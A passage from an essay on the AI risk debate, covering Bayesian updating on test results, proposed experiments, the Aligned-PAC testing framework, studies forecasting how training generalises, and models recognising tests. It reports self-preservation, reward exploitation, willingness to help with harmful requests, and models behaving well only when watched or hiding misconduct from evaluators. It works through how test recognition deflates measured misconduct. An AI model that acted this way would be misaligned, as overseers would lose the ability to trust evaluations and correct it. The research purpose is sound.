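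By the laws of probability, if bad conduct makes a theory more likely, good conduct must make it less likely, though perhaps only slightly. Say you give the pessimists' theory a 50% chance, and it predicts good conduct in a test with 90% probability because it holds that early success is misleading. If the rival theory predicts good conduct with 95% probability, seeing it should lower your estimate only to 49%, while seeing bad conduct should raise it to 67%. But if the pessimists had given good conduct only an even chance, seeing it should lower your estimate to 34%. How much a result should change your estimate therefore depends heavily on what the pessimists expected before the test, and Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to explain results afterwards.

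A claim that is hard to test may still be true. The optimists' confidence about superhuman systems is equally untested, and where the two theories predict the same behaviour from present models, that behaviour supports neither. Great confidence in a prediction that nobody can check would be suspicious on either side.

There may also be more chances to check than Soares expects. Barnett and colleagues think AI systems will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable. They compare systems at these stages to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world. Pope, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, points out that AI systems already help to improve AI and already explore and learn from new data. Researchers can therefore study the risks of both processes now. These studies should show at least the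 beginning of the important change if it is gradual, but they will miss it if it is abrupt, as Soares expects.

### What the mechanisms predict about present systems

Neither side's forecast about superintelligence can be tested today, but both rest on claims about how training works that also apply to existing models. The list below gives some experiments for which the two sides should predict different results.

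| Experiment | What the pessimists' mechanisms predict | What the optimists' mechanisms predict |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on ratings that contain a known, consistent mistake | The model exploits the mistake, and more ratings of the same kind don't help | The model mostly does what the raters meant |
| Give a policy and its reward model the same unfamiliar tasks | The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates | The reward model stays accurate after the policy begins to fail |
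| Give a model a false belief and an unwanted desire, then let it work unsupervised | It corrects the belief but not reliably the desire | Its other values lead it to drop the desire as well |
| Let agents learn from their own work | Skill improves and conduct gets worse | Conduct keeps up, at least while people supervise |

Researchers have tried versions of the first and last experiments, and the results lean towards the pessimists' view. Models trained on human approval became more convincing but not more often right, and several agents grew less safe with experience. The third experiment would test Bushnaq's argument most directly, and it would not require a superhuman system. Researchers could train a model to make a systematic error in arithmetic and to steer users towards one brand of software, give it a few thousand ordinary tasks and a notebook for recording lessons, and then measure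 how much of each fault remained. They would need several pairs of faults, because a single desire might be unusually easy to keep or to lose.

### Success on requirements that training left out

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a general way to test whether training has captured what people intend. It builds on PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a mathematical framework for working out how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples of the same kind. The paper's version, Aligned-PAC, also tests whether a system does well on new kinds of requirement.

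They begin with a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Its training score is an average over all driving, so rare hazards barely affect it. If the car faces a hazard at one moment in a million and assigns a 50% probability to driving into it, the usual loss function adds 0.69 at that moment, but only 0.0000007 to the average. A tiny improvement in predicting a driver's position on a wide, empty road would outweigh that, so the car's score could improve while the car became far more dangerous.

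Developers could instead write many separate requirements, such as stopping fully at stop signs and avoiding obstacles. In Aligned-PAC, each requirement has three parts: a way to score errors, a set of situations in which to score them, and the highest acceptable average error. A system gets no credit for exceeding a requirement, so smooth driving can't make up for hitting a pedestrian. Developers can also give a hazard as much weight as they choose, however rarely it occurs on the road.

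Developers would train the system on some of these requirements and hold out the rest. If the system meets the training requirements but fails many of the others, it has learned to satisfy those particular requirements and not the intention behind them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define the mis-alignment gap as the average violation across all requirements minus the average across the training ones, with each violation squared so that large ones count for more.

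The paper's main bound is on how much testing it takes to measure this gap. To halve the uncertainty, developers need about four times as many fresh requirements and four times as many test examples. The paper also proves that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. The bound doesn't depend on how large or complicated the system is, as long as developers finish training it before they draw the test requirements. If they use the results to improve the system, they need new requirements to test it again.

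A second result gives a simpler pass-or-fail test. For example, developers could test a system on 600 fresh requirements, with 35 examples of each and errors measured from 0 to 1, and accept it only if it passes every requirement. A system that exceeds the acceptable error by more than 0.1 on over 1% of requirements would have at most a 5% chance of passing. By the same formula, lowering that 1% to one in a million would require testing about six million requirements.

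This makes the dispute considerably more precise but leaves its hardest parts open, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge. They don't know how many training requirements a system needs before it will meet unseen ones. Their training method repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements a system is failing. They prove that the resulting system meets all the training requirements under strong assumptions, including that a single model could comfortably meet every requirement, but the proof doesn't cover unseen requirements.

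All the guarantees also apply only to the collection of requirements that developers draw from. A collection of thousands of near-duplicates could omit an important part of what the developers intend. An AI could help write more varied requirements, but it might miss some of the same things as the system under test. Yudkowsky worries about situations that nobody can foresee or safely stage, and the collection can't include a requirement that nobody has thought of. Even within the collection, a system that fails one requirement in a thousand may fail the one about accepting shutdown.

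The framework could still help measure skill and conduct on a common scale. Developers could write requirements for both, train the system on some of each, and compare the share of unseen requirements it meets for each. The comparison would depend on how strict they made each kind of requirement, so they would have to set the acceptable errors before seeing any results.

### Predicting generalisation before training

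In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict". Researchers can test this on a small scale by forecasting how a given kind of training will affect a model's wider behaviour. If their forecasts are accurate, the effects of training are more predictable than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest.

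Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, assembled over 5,000 questions about whether further training on a given set of data would make a particular failure clearly more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 sets of training data and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. A forecaster's score is how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure clearly increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models predicting how the training would affect them scored 0.45.

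A more structured method scored 0.80. An AI reads the training data and rates how consistently and how broadly it encourages misconduct. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how common the failure usually is and how often the model already shows it. On a balanced set of questions, the method was right 69.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for two of the strongest AI models. The researchers fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new data. Predicting the behaviour of stronger models from weaker ones is what matters for safety, but all five are well behind today's best. The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the ratings to remove suspect examples from real training data, models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to those questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

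Hunter and colleagues studied how training one trait changes others. They gave three models 50 examples of a trait such as cooperation or risk-taking, then measured 23 other traits. The table shows how closely various predictions matched the changes, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no match.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
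| Instructing the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The model's average change after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| A forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| How similar traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast about itself | 0.24 |

The best method requires running the same training on another model first, so it is closer to a trial than to a theory. Some effects would have been hard to guess. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, and training a model to say it is sentient strengthened its tendency to preserve itself. The third row is also a problem for the optimists. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, changed in much the same way whatever trait it learned. It cared less about the user, refused fewer harmful requests and came to resemble the model it was before assistant training. That suggests its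 alignment was shallow, but Hunter and colleagues didn't check whether its skills eroded too. They also ran each experiment only once.

Liu and colleagues asked a similar question about 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained four models on one value at a time and measured support for the others. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted how training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The similarity of the models' internal activations when they applied the values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45 out of an achievable maximum of about 0.89.

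Forecasts this accurate are good enough to flag risky training data, but not to certify a system. They show that generalisation is partly regular, which counts against the strongest claims that it is unpredictable. However, all three teams studied brief further training, and none tested how autonomous learning or prolonged further reinforcement learning would affect a model's conduct.

### When a model recognises a test

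All this evidence depends on a model acting in tests as it would in real use. Hunter and colleagues note that a deceptive model could tell tests from real use and behave well only when it thinks someone is watching.

Good test results are weaker evidence of alignment in more capable models, because those models are better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it believes are real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its developers will observe misconduct in 2% of them. If a more capable successor behaves the same way but recognises 98%, they will observe misconduct in 0.2%. The measured rate has fallen by 90%, although conduct in real use hasn't changed.

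Aligned-PAC's guarantees would fail in the same way. Suppose a system would violate 5% of requirements in real use but recognises the tests for 98% of them. It would then violate only 0.1% of requirements in testing and have a better than even chance of passing all 600 tests.

Skill scores are less vulnerable than alignment scores to a model noticing that someone is testing it. A model can hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, but it can't fake one it lacks. Comparing how much of each score carries over to a new setting could therefore favour alignment simply because the model noticed the test in both settings.

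A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better, and it isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. If Claude read Anthropic's blackmail tests as fiction, for example, the tests may have exaggerated the danger. Researchers can check whether a test overstates or understates the danger by varying how artificial it looks while keeping the temptation the same. If misconduct becomes more common as the test becomes more realistic, the original score was too favourable.

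Chen and colleagues warn that developers who retrain a model each time it fails a test may teach it to do well on those particular tests, or even to hide its misconduct. This is one reason they want to forecast failures from the training data, which a model can't alter by behaving well. But their forecasts still depend on how earlier models behaved in tests, so they would be too favourable if those models recognised the tests and hid their misconduct.
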